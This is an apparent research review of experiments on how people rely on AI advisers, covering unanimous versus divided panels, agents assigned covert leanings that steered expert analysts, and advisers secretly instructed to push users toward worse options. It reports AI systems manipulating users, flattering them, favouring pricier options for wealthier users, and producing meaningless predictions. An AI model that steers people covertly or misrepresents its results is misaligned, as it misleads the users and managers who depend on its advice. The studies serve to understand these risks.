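Each adviser was a decision tree rather than a language model. A decision tree is a small program that makes a prediction through a series of tests, such as whether a person works more than 40 hours a week. The researchers trained many slightly different trees on the same 500 profiles and kept only those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test profiles right. Every adviser therefore got 70% of the test profiles right, but not always the same ones. GPT-4o then turned the three facts that had most influenced each prediction into a short explanation.

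Participants read advice that seemed much like a language model's, so the experiment is a reasonable guide to how people respond to several AI verdicts. However, it can't show how often a panel of real language models would agree, or be wrong together.

Tsuchiya and Baba used three main measures of reliance, all for cases where a participant's first answer differed from that of the panel's majority. They measured how often participants switched to the majority's answer, how often they switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their own correct answer when the majority was wrong.

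Suppose a participant disagrees with the panel on 20 profiles, and the panel is right on 12 of them while she is right on the other 8. If she switches to the panel's answer on 9 of the 12 and 4 of the 8, her switching rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. She has accepted 75% of the good advice and kept 50% of her own correct answers. A participant who always followed the panel would accept all the good advice but keep none of her own correct answers, so a high switching rate alone is a poor measure of decision quality.

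### Three advisers helped, but five added little

People with three advisers were right about income 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. The median score on dating was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. The number of advisers made no significant difference on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any of the three subjects.

These gains are modest. A participant who copied any single adviser on every profile would have scored exactly 70%, but the typical participant in the dating task scored lower than that even with three advisers. People lost accuracy by following the advice selectively.

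Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that there may be an optimal panel size, but they report no significant difference in accuracy between three advisers and five, so their results don't establish that three are better. On the dating task, the advantage of five advisers over one was close to significant. Each group had only 26 to 32 people. A company could conclude that going from three advisers to five is unlikely to bring a large improvement, but not that the extra two do harm.

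Adding advisers also had little effect on how often people followed the panel. On income, they switched in 54% of cases with one adviser, 64% with three and 60% with five, and none of these differences was significant. How the advisers voted had a much larger effect.

### Unanimous and divided panels

The table shows, in percent, how often participants switched to the majority and how often they kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong.

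| Advisers' vote | Income: switched | Income: kept correct answer | Reoffending: switched | Reoffending: kept correct answer | Dating: switched | Dating: kept correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 54 | 49 | 33 | 73 | 43 | 56 |
| 3–0 | 84 | 21 | 56 | 42 | 63 | 32 |
| 2–1 | 44 | 60 | 28 | 75 | 35 | 65 |
| 5–0 | 88 | 20 | 67 | 58 | 65 | 44 |
| 4–1 | 74 | 51 | 38 | 50 | 42 | 62 |
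| 3–2 | 30 | 68 | 21 | 84 | 28 | 67 |

With three advisers, a unanimous panel persuaded people about twice as often as a divided one on every subject. On income, people accepted 90% of correct advice from a unanimous panel but only 46% from a 2–1 majority. But when the panel was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a divided one.

Unanimity also made people more confident. After a 3–0 vote, average confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 6, and after a 2–1 vote it fell by about 0.2.

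In panels of five, one dissenter reduced switching from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating. The drop on income, from 88% to 74%, was not significant. Each question had only two possible answers, so the dissenter agreed with the participant whenever the participant disagreed with the majority.

Tsuchiya and Baba present the dissenter as a protection against overreliance, but the evidence from panels of five is weak. One dissenter did not significantly increase the share of correct initial answers that people kept on any subject. On reoffending, it made people reject much more good advice. They accepted 68% of correct advice from a unanimous panel, but only 35% when one adviser dissented. Among people who had first disagreed with the majority, 67% of final answers were right after a 5–0 vote and 37% after a 4–1 vote.

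The figures for keeping a correct answer against a unanimous panel of five are especially uncertain because they rest on very few cases. People rarely disagreed with a unanimous panel that was also wrong, and the spread of the results suggests that many participants had only one or two such cases.

When a panel of five split 3–2, consulting it did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any subject, whereas a 4–1 vote improved it on all three. The researchers attribute this to confusion and information overload. Some participants complained that disagreement confused them, but average ratings of confusion did not differ significantly between panel sizes. A simpler explanation is that a 3–2 vote contains little information. If the advisers' errors were independent, it would be no more informative than one adviser's opinion, as the earlier calculation showed.

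Participants seem to have given it even less weight than that. On income, they switched to the advice of a 3–2 majority in 30% of cases and to that of a single adviser in 54%, and the other two topics show the same pattern. The comparison is rough, because different people faced the two situations and the profiles that divided the panel were probably harder. But it suggests that managers who see a close vote may discount advice they would have found acceptable from one agent.

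The researchers used the trees' own predictions as the votes and recorded which profiles produced agreement, rather than assigning votes at random. On income, even before seeing the advice, people were more confident in their answers for profiles on which the three advisers agreed. The differences between unanimous and divided panels may therefore partly reflect the profiles themselves.

### Faces and names

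Many products give their agents names and portraits, so Tsuchiya and Baba also tested whether this changes how people respond. They showed 88 new participants panels of three advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational tone. A separate check with 61 people confirmed that the change was noticeable, as ratings of whether the advisers seemed to have a personality rose from 1.4 to 4.1 on the scale from 0 to 6.

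Accuracy and reliance did not change significantly on any subject. People found the human-like panel more useful for dating, and when they used it for income, they felt more strongly that the decision was their own. The researchers suggest that people see a plain AI as an authority on numbers and that a human face weakens this impression.

With about 30 people per group, the test could reliably detect only differences in switching of roughly 18 percentage points or more. The researchers also reused the plain panel's results from the first part of the study instead of randomly assigning people to plain or human-like advisers. A small effect of faces and names is still quite possible.

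Looking human is also different from belonging to the same group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 version of Asch's experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group. This suggests that calling an agent "your finance team" could matter more than giving it a face, though the Tokyo experiment did not test this.

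### Is following a unanimous panel conformity?

Someone who changes their answer to match a unanimous panel may simply be reasoning well. Sasahara and colleagues, who discuss the Tokyo experiment, argue that it is reasonable to follow unanimous advisers as long as the advisers' errors are independent.

Tsuchiya and Baba accept that some participants were counting votes, but argue that social conformity also had an effect. They give four reasons, some much stronger than others.

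People followed the majority most on income, where they were most likely to see the AI as knowledgeable. This is equally consistent with informational conformity and with sound reasoning, since people should give more weight to an adviser who knows more.

The researchers also argue that people did not apply a strict majority rule, because accuracy should then have kept rising with the size of the panel, and it did not. But the trees had all learned from the same 500 profiles and probably shared many errors, so even someone who always followed the majority might have gained little from two more advisers.

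Their third reason is that, in some cases, people who felt more pressure or rated the AI as more intelligent switched more often. In the first part of the study, the researchers calculated 18 correlations of this kind, and three were significant. About one would be expected by chance. Only one of the three involved pressure (a correlation of 0.42, on reoffending with five advisers), and average ratings of pressure were low in every group, between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6. People with a single adviser gave similar ratings, so there is little sign that a larger panel made the average participant feel pressured.

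The remaining evidence comes from the participants' comments. One wrote that when the panel formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". Another described changing their mind after thinking "in terms of majority voting". These comments make it plausible that both processes occurred, but they don't show how common either was.

The effect of one dissenter helps separate the two explanations. A single ally should make a large difference to someone who mainly dislikes standing alone, as it did for Asch's participants. In Tokyo, people with one adviser on their side still switched to the other four's view in 38% to 74% of cases. Someone weighing evidence would do this, because four advisers against one are still a strong sign that the majority is right.

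Overall, the results are consistent with people following AI panels mainly because they think the panels are right. This is informational conformity as defined earlier, but it can also be good reasoning, so it is more useful to ask whether people give the panels' agreement the right weight than whether they conform.

### How much weight the agreement deserved

The published figures allow a rough answer for income. Let s be the share of cases in which a unanimous panel of three was right when it contradicted a participant. People accepted 90% of the correct advice, kept 21% of their own correct answers, and ended up right in 57% of these cases. Therefore:

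0.57 = s × 0.90 + (1 − s) × 0.21

This gives s = 0.52. The result is approximate because the inputs are averages across participants, but it predicts a switching rate of 85%, close to the actual 84%. When a unanimous panel contradicted someone about income, it was right only about half the time. The same calculation gives 46% for a unanimous panel of five.

Independent advisers would have deserved far more trust. Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time are all right on 34.3% of questions and all wrong on 2.7%. If they contradict a person who is right 64% of the time, and whose errors are also independent, the probability that the advisers are right is:

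(0.343 × 0.36) / (0.343 × 0.36 + 0.027 × 0.64) = 0.88

The gap between 88% and 52% probably comes from shared errors. Each tree had learned the typical links between education, hours and income, so they could all be wrong about a well-educated person with an unusually low income. The panel would still be right on most profiles where it was unanimous, but many of those were easy and participants had already got them right.

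The same calculation suggests that on reoffending and dating, unanimous panels were right about nine times in ten when they contradicted someone, although these estimates are much less precise. People switched less often on these tasks than on income, so they trusted unanimous panels most on the task where those panels were least reliable. They had little way of knowing this, because they saw the correct answers for only three practice cases.

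A manager faces the same difficulty. He or she needs to know how often the agents are right when they contradict the manager, which may be much less often than when they all agree. A company could estimate this from past decisions with known outcomes if it had recorded the manager's first view.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a German experiment, tested more directly what happens when agreement has no value as evidence. In it, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. For each car, GPT-5.1 gave one assessment based on the photographs, another based on the technical details, and a combined recommendation. Some participants saw only the combined recommendation, and others saw all three.

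The researchers chose the cars so that the recommendation was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate assessments agreed. The recommendation was therefore no more likely to be correct when the assessments agreed, but participants still followed it more often when they could see the agreement.

Across all the cars, showing people the separate assessments raised the share of correct advice they followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they rejected from 41.9% to 35.8%. The assessments made people follow the advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad.

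Agreement is usually evidence, and nobody had told the participants that these cars were an exception, so they were not foolish to respond to it. But the experiment shows that people respond to visible agreement without knowing whether it is evidence in that case.

Visible disagreement had no effect on the German participants' decisions, which is surprising given the Tokyo results. Perhaps this is because they also always saw a combined recommendation, which seemed to settle the conflict, whereas people in Tokyo saw only the separate verdicts. Neither experiment tested this, but if it is right, a reporting agent that lists the specialists' disagreements and then ends with a firm recommendation may leave the manager no more cautious than if it had left them out.

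### Why another experiment reached the opposite conclusion

Song and colleagues concluded from discussions of social issues that people don't treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of accuracy. They suggest that people think the agents run on the same system or data, and so see a second agent as merely repeating the first. Tsuchiya and Baba call their results "an important counterexample".

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Song and colleagues measured influence by asking participants to rate statements such as "My decision was influenced by the opinion of the agent(s)". A person could endorse that statement after hearing one persuasive agent, so the ratings are a poor test of whether agreement among agents adds influence. The topics also had no agreed correct answer, so people had less reason to treat the number of agents as evidence.

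The agents in that experiment also split a fixed set of arguments between them, so five agents supplied no more evidence than one. In Tokyo, each adviser added its own prediction and reasons, so people who respond sensibly to evidence could behave differently in the two experiments. The Tokyo result seems the better guide for a manager's forecasts.

### Expert teams with two AI teammates

The participants in Tokyo were laypeople judging strangers. Managers usually know something about the subject, as do experienced quiz players, so a quiz tournament is a useful comparison. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams, each with two AI agents as teammates. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer, saw each agent's answer, confidence and reasons, and then gave a final answer.

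The players' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for those of a randomly chosen agent.

Teams were again persuaded by agreement between agents. When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one agent was right.

The most worrying cases were the 31 in which the players started with a wrong answer, one agent confirmed it and the other gave the right answer. The players failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these cases (64.5%), compared with 3.9% of all cases in which they were wrong and the right answer was available. The exact rate is uncertain with so few cases, but the difference is very large.

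An ally can therefore help people hold on to a wrong answer as well as a right one. If the same applies to managers, one sycophantic agent could do a lot of damage in an otherwise good team, because its support would give the manager a reason to dismiss the agent that had found the mistake.

The evidence on false agreement is less clear. Gor and colleagues write that teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when both agents agreed on a wrong one. But their detailed breakdown shows no such cases. It implies that teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 11 times in all, and that the agents disagreed every time.

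They also report that whenever teams revised an answer by following the agents' agreement, the new answer was correct. But this result excludes questions on which neither the players nor the agents had the right answer, where two agents could have agreed on a mistake and misled the team.

Agreement was probably better evidence in the quiz than in Tokyo, because the quiz questions had many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two advisers who are both wrong must agree, but two agents that fail to recognise a painter can name different ones. This advantage shrinks when models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

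The quiz players also had a chance to learn which agents to trust. When the two agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Managers who make a few large decisions a year and wait years for the results will have far fewer chances to learn this.

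## A trial of how an agent's leanings shape an expert's recommendation

Many of the choices behind a business decision have several defensible answers and no correct one, so nobody can find out whether an agent was right, as quiz players soon do. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The post summarises a trial that tested this assumption. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report the trial in full in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. The participants were analysts with one agent each, so applying the results to managers with several agents is an inference.

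### Four choices and a recommendation

The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (using data to estimate what effect something had) to analyse the records of a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had chosen to sign up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service or stop it. The board would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), all the participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

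The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They had to make four analytical choices before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for all five decisions:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
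| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels and adjust for other differences |
| Farms covered | Only those that enrolled | The full membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the options can lead to different conclusions. Suppose the service raises yields per hectare by 6% and operating costs by 4%. The gain per hectare easily passes the board's test, but the gain per unit of cost is only 1.9% (1.06 / 1.04 − 1), which fails. 新智元 reports that each of the four choices in the trial could move the estimate by several percentage points.

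For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. One analyst's agent might therefore make a fair case for yield per hectare because farmers are short of land, while another's might make a fair case for yield per unit of cost because advice has to pay for itself.

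KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent influenced experts by "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely mentioned why a competent analyst might prefer the other.

### The flip rate

An analyst who agrees with an agent may simply have reached the same view independently. To separate influence from coincidence, the researchers compared people whose agents leaned in opposite directions:

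flip rate = chance of choosing A when the agent leans to A − chance of choosing A when the agent leans to B

The flip rate is 0 if the agent's lean makes no difference and 1 if people always follow it. Suppose 25 analysts have an agent that favours yield per hectare, and 21 of them (84%) choose that measure. Another 25 have an agent that favours yield per unit of cost, and 3 of them (12%) choose yield per hectare. The flip rate is then 0.84 − 0.12 = 0.72.

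That was the average across the four analytical choices. It means participants followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, as 43 of the 50 analysts in the example do. When a fair coin decides the agent's lean, the share who follow it is (1 + flip rate) / 2, so 50% would appear to follow even an agent with no influence.

When the agent argued against a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. But in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference first. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal pulls later judgements towards it. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

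A manager who reads the agents' report before forming a view is in much the same position as those analysts and may be easier to influence than participants in most experiments on advice.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

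### How earlier choices settled the recommendation

The agent's lean had a much weaker effect on the recommendation itself. The flip rate was 17 points (p = 0.069), so a gap at least this large would turn up about 7% of the time if the lean had no effect. The result isn't significant at the usual 5% level, but the sample was so small that the result is compatible both with no effect and with an effect of 30 points.

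The researchers also tested whether an agent's leaning could lead people to recommend a policy that did not fit their own estimate. The difference was 23 points, with a p-value of 0.110, so this question also remains open.

The analysts did not make the final decision independently. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the four earlier leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A coin flip had set each lean, so the prediction used no information about the analysts' own views.

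This is probably because the recommendation left little to argue about. By that stage the analyst had an estimate and knew the board's threshold. If the estimate was 7%, an honest agent could say little in favour of closing the service, and if it was 1%, little in favour of extending it. The analyst had much more freedom earlier, when choosing what to measure and which farms to count. At that point the conversation was about statistics, and the analyst may not have noticed that the choice of measure would also help decide the service's future.

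The effects of several leans can add up. As a rough guide:

average change in the estimate = sum over the choices of (flip rate × difference between the two options)

Suppose the two options differ by 2 percentage points in each of the four choices. Reversing an agent's lean on one choice shifts the average estimate by 0.72 × 2, or 1.44 points. Reversing all four leans shifts it by 5.76 points, far more than the gap between 3% and 4% that the board cares about. The formula assumes that the effects add up, but they may not in real data, where the choice of measure can change how much the weighting matters.

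The 82% figure is tentative. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance. There were also only about three participants, on average, for each of the 16 possible combinations of four coin flips. A repeat trial might well give a figure closer to 70% or 90%, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact number.

Keeping the final decision therefore gives a manager little protection if agents have already chosen the measures. In the earlier hiring example, the choice between ranking the finalists by revenue and by growth probably affects the decision more than anything the agents say about whom to hire.

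### What the analysts knew about the influence

Afterwards, the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately but were less clear about where their reasons had come from. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned a position, and that people who followed the agent's lean every time were as confident as everyone else.

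The 15% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people asked to justify a method normally give reasons for it and don't say who suggested it. Some participants may have known that the idea was the agent's. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. Either way, a board reading these justifications would have seen what looked like 50 independent experts giving sensible reasons, and could not have known that chance had determined most of the methods.

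Other studies give clearer evidence that people are bad at noticing what influences them. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers altered the listed prices of properties and asked estate agents and students to value them. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they relied on the false prices as heavily as the students did. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

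Suggested wording can have a similar effect. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on experiments published in *Science Advances* in which people wrote about social issues using a biased autocomplete tool. Their opinions moved towards the tool's bias. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that there were over 2,500 participants and that they were unaware of the influence. Neither warning people about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards prevented the shift. A label on a manager's report saying that AI advice may be biased would probably not achieve much either.

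Usage records can also fail to show this influence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made around 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take. A language model read each session and attributed every decision to the user or to Claude. If an analyst in the trial had typed "let's use yield per hectare" after the agent recommended it, this method might have attributed the decision to the analyst. The two findings are therefore compatible, because people can formally make most of the decisions while an agent's arguments determine many of them.

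### Faster and better work, but a small trial

The agent was also useful. Eleven more analysts did the same task without it, and IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. According to 新智元, the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the comparison was not randomised, and they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Even so, six flawed analyses out of 11 against about three out of 50 is a large gap. A company that took the agent away to protect its analysts' independence could end up with more flawed analyses.

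Expertise may protect people better against an agent's mistakes than against its leanings. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals spent half an hour working with an AI agent on a task that a software company had used in hiring. They had to predict which employees would leave, but the data did not record who had left. Left to itself, the agent used other figures to invent a substitute for the missing information, then "predicted" the substitute from those same figures, so its impressive accuracy was meaningless.

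Eleven of the 20 analyses contained this error. People with more data science expertise were more likely to break the problem into parts, question assumptions and check the agent's work, but they finished less of the task. Those who delegated more finished more but were more likely to submit something invalid. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed, which is another reason not to rely on managers' own accounts.

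Ma and colleagues' task contained an error for a careful expert to find, but the Anthropic trial did not, because yield per hectare is a sound measure. In such a case, a reviewer who checks the agent's work for mistakes will approve it whichever way the agent leans.

Because both options were defensible, the trial is also limited in how much harm it can show. Following the agent was not overreliance in the sense used here, since nobody accepted a wrong answer. An analyst with no preference between two sound methods saves time and loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion.

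Two defensible options are not always interchangeable. Counting every farm equally gives small farms more weight than counting them by production, and the board might have had a strong view about that if asked. The problem is mainly that a coin toss could decide a value judgement belonging to the board without the analyst or the board discussing it, and less that the analysts followed the agent.

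The trial had other weaknesses. It used one task with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. People who know their own industry might resist the agent's influence more, particularly on a question such as whether land or money is scarcer.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing, after seeing the data, whichever analysis gives the most striking result. A flip rate of 0.72 is too large for late registration to explain, but late registration is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline result for the recommendation.

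### Leans that nobody assigned

The agent in the trial had instructions to take a side, so it may have argued more persistently than ordinary agents do, and the flip rate may be higher than it would be in everyday use. But agents without such instructions also have leanings. When the researchers ran the agent with no assigned position, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick.

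Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found consistent preferences in five leading models. When simulated users asked for advice on donations, all five gave advice in line with their own preferences without being told to. The preferences had little or no effect on how well the models answered factual questions, and no detectable effect on complex tasks. A company that tests only an agent's competence could therefore miss the leanings in its advice.

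An agent's expectations can also affect how it reads data. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what they represented. The agents concluded that there was an effect most often when the description fitted their existing beliefs, and least often when it contradicted them. This can be reasonable, since a good analyst also asks for stronger evidence of a surprising claim. But a manager who sees only the conclusion can't tell how much of it came from the company's data and how much from the model's prior beliefs.

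Some leanings work against the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 tests in which 13 agents chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for users whose personal details they could see. Eight agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made the same requests, and some did so even when told to find the cheapest. Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the Anthropic trial, showed the largest effect. This suggests that an agent with access to a company's email might recommend more expensive suppliers to a manager whose department looks rich.

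### If several agents each made one choice

In a team, different agents might make the choices that a single agent argued for in the trial. No experiment has tested this arrangement with managers, so what follows is an inference.

Suppose the cooperative's manager has four agents, one for each analytical choice, and that each choice either adds 1 point to an estimate of 3.5% or subtracts 1 point from it. Suppose also that the manager follows each agent's lean 86% of the time, independently of the other choices. If all four agents lean towards the higher estimate, the result exceeds 4% whenever the manager follows at least three of them:

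0.86⁴ + 4 × 0.86³ × 0.14 = 0.547 + 0.356 = 0.903

The table compares this with a team whose agents lean in opposite directions and with a manager who picks each option at random. The figures are rounded.

| Agents' leans | Estimate above 4% | Between 3% and 4% | Below 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four towards a higher estimate | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Two towards higher, two towards lower | 20% | 61% | 20% |
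| None, options picked at random | 31% | 38% | 31% |

When all the agents lean the same way, the service almost always passes the board's test, although no agent has recommended extending it. The manager would see four specialists each making a separate technical point, and might take the high estimate as a finding about farming.

Opposing leans cancel out on average, but the manager still hears only one side of each choice, because only one agent advises on the measure and only one on the weighting. The estimate also falls near the threshold more often than it would by chance, which could make a good or bad service look borderline.

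Opposite leanings cancel out only if the choices also affect the estimate about equally. If the choice of measure moves the estimate by 3 percentage points and the other three choices move it by 1 point each, the agent in charge of the measure decides the outcome. Suppose that agent and one other lean towards a higher estimate, and the other two lean towards a lower one. A manager who follows all four agents then arrives at 3.5 + 3 + 1 − 1 − 1, or 5.5%.

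In a hub system like Open Executive, the manager might never see the separate choices, and would then follow every leaning by default. Four agents leaning towards a higher estimate would produce 7.5% every time.

Whether a real team would lean in one direction depends partly on its models. Agents that share a model are likely to share its preferences, as they do its errors. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that many teams using the same model could produce a false consensus. But one model's preferences needn't all favour the same outcome. It might prefer a measure that raises the estimate and a weighting that lowers it, so a company would have to work out the combined effect on its own decisions.

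### Advisers with a hidden aim

All of this can happen without anyone wanting a particular outcome, but *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*, by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, reports an experiment on advisers that did have an aim. It appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others dealt with personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each case had one best option and three worse ones.

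One adviser was neutral. A second had secret instructions to steer the user towards a particular worse option. It earned 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another of the worse options and none for the best. A third had the same aim and a set of established manipulation tactics. The misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold. The rate of such preferences rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems.

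These 38 points measure the difference between a biased adviser and a neutral one, whereas the 72-point flip rate in the Anthropic trial compares agents that lean in opposite directions. The flip rate counts the push both ways, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If analysts with a neutral agent had split evenly, a lean in one direction would have moved them from 50% to 86%, or 36 points. The effects in the PNAS experiment and the Anthropic trial may therefore be about equally strong, but the tasks differ too much for a more exact comparison.

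However, people in the PNAS experiment ended up preferring options that were worse for them, which is overreliance, while the analysts in the Anthropic trial chose between sound alternatives. The PNAS choices were hypothetical, and the advisers had the participants' personality profiles and at least ten turns of conversation in which to use them, advantages that a business adviser might not have.

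Most participants still found the misaligned advisers helpful. For purchases, 87% found the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful and 79% the adviser that also had tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. A company that asks managers if they are satisfied with their agents would probably not discover that an agent had been working for a supplier.

The tactics did not reliably increase the effect, but they may have made people more suspicious. An earlier version of the article, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports that nobody who discussed purchases with the neutral adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the adviser had a hidden aim alone, 13% mentioned such signs without being asked, and when it also used tactics, 29% did. Each group had only about 39 people, so the difference between 13% and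 29% could be due to chance.

When someone has written a hidden aim into an agent's instructions, an auditor who reads them can remove it and ask who is responsible. An unintended leaning may have no instruction behind it and no one responsible for it, and each argument the agent makes can be true. To detect such a leaning, a company would have to run the same decision many times and see which options the agent keeps choosing.

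## Who feels responsible when an "AI employee" did the work

A manager who acts on an AI agent's advice still answers for the decision, even if nobody intended the agent's leaning. How strongly managers feel this may depend on whether their company presents the agent as software or as a colleague. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, then tested whether calling an agent an "AI employee" changed how carefully they checked its work. Across all participants, the label had no significant effect on any main measure. The striking results reported in the press come from the minority of managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisational charts.

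### AI agents on the organisational chart

In the survey, 23% of managers reported that their company lists AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows, and 31% reported that its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives saw AI agents more as coworkers than as tools, so many executives may think of agents this way before their companies officially treat them as coworkers.

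Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a fixed role in the company, which may include its own tasks, access to data and some authority to act. It often uses the same technology as an agent that staff operate themselves. Their invented example is "Heath Ledger", a finance agent with a job title and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and recommends whether to pay, but a human manager must approve payments.

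The 23% figure may be too high for companies in general. The researchers recruited through a professional expert network, and about 80% of the participants used language models at least weekly. Large companies were also more likely to put agents on their charts.

### One set of documents, three authors

In January 2026, about a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers read job descriptions, and finance managers read budgets.

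Everyone read the same documents, but with one of three introductions. One group read that they had drafted the documents themselves with an AI tool. Another read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's chart. The rest read the same description of the author, except that it was Alex, a human employee.

These introductions differed in how long the AI had been in use, as well as in its label. The manager had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an established agent, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the word "employee" from the effect of time on the team.

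The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines the share of flagged passages that were real errors (precision) with the share of real errors that the manager flagged (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 8 of them correctly, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53. A manager can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious mistake.

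Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. The researchers expected most to say yes if there was no penalty for asking, and almost all did. They had therefore prepared a second version of the question, in which managers who asked for a review gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors but lost three if they had caught more. Finally, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system.

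The table shows the percentage-point change in the results when the label was "AI employee" instead of "AI tool". The brackets give the average under the tool label.

| | All managers | Companies without agents on charts | Companies with agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection (F1 × 100) | −0.4 (48) | +1.5 (49) | −6.9 (44) |
| Asked for review at a price | +2.6 (46) | −3.1 (45) | +22.1 (50) |
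| Responsibility given to themselves | −1.7 (59) | +0.5 (62) | −9.3 (51) |
| Responsibility given to the AI | +3.2 (14) | +1.7 (12) | +8.4 (19) |

Across all managers, an average drop of more than about 4 points in error detection is unlikely, given the margin of error. A company that has never treated AI as staff has little reason to expect the label alone to make its managers careless. Faces and names made no significant difference in the Tokyo experiment either.

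In companies with AI agents on their organization charts, error detection fell by 6.9 points, or 16% of its starting score, and requests for review rose by 22.1 points, or 44%.

### How far to trust the subgroup

If the subgroup made up 23% of those who returned, as it did in the survey, it had about 190 managers, or roughly 60 for each of the three labels. Given the published standard errors, the true drop in error detection could be anything from almost nothing to about 13 points.

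The strength of the evidence also varies between outcomes. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of company, a difference as large as the one in requests for review would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. The figure is about 30 in 1,000 for error detection and about 60 in 1,000 for the responsibility that managers gave themselves. The best-known finding, that managers shift responsibility to the AI, therefore has some of the weakest support.

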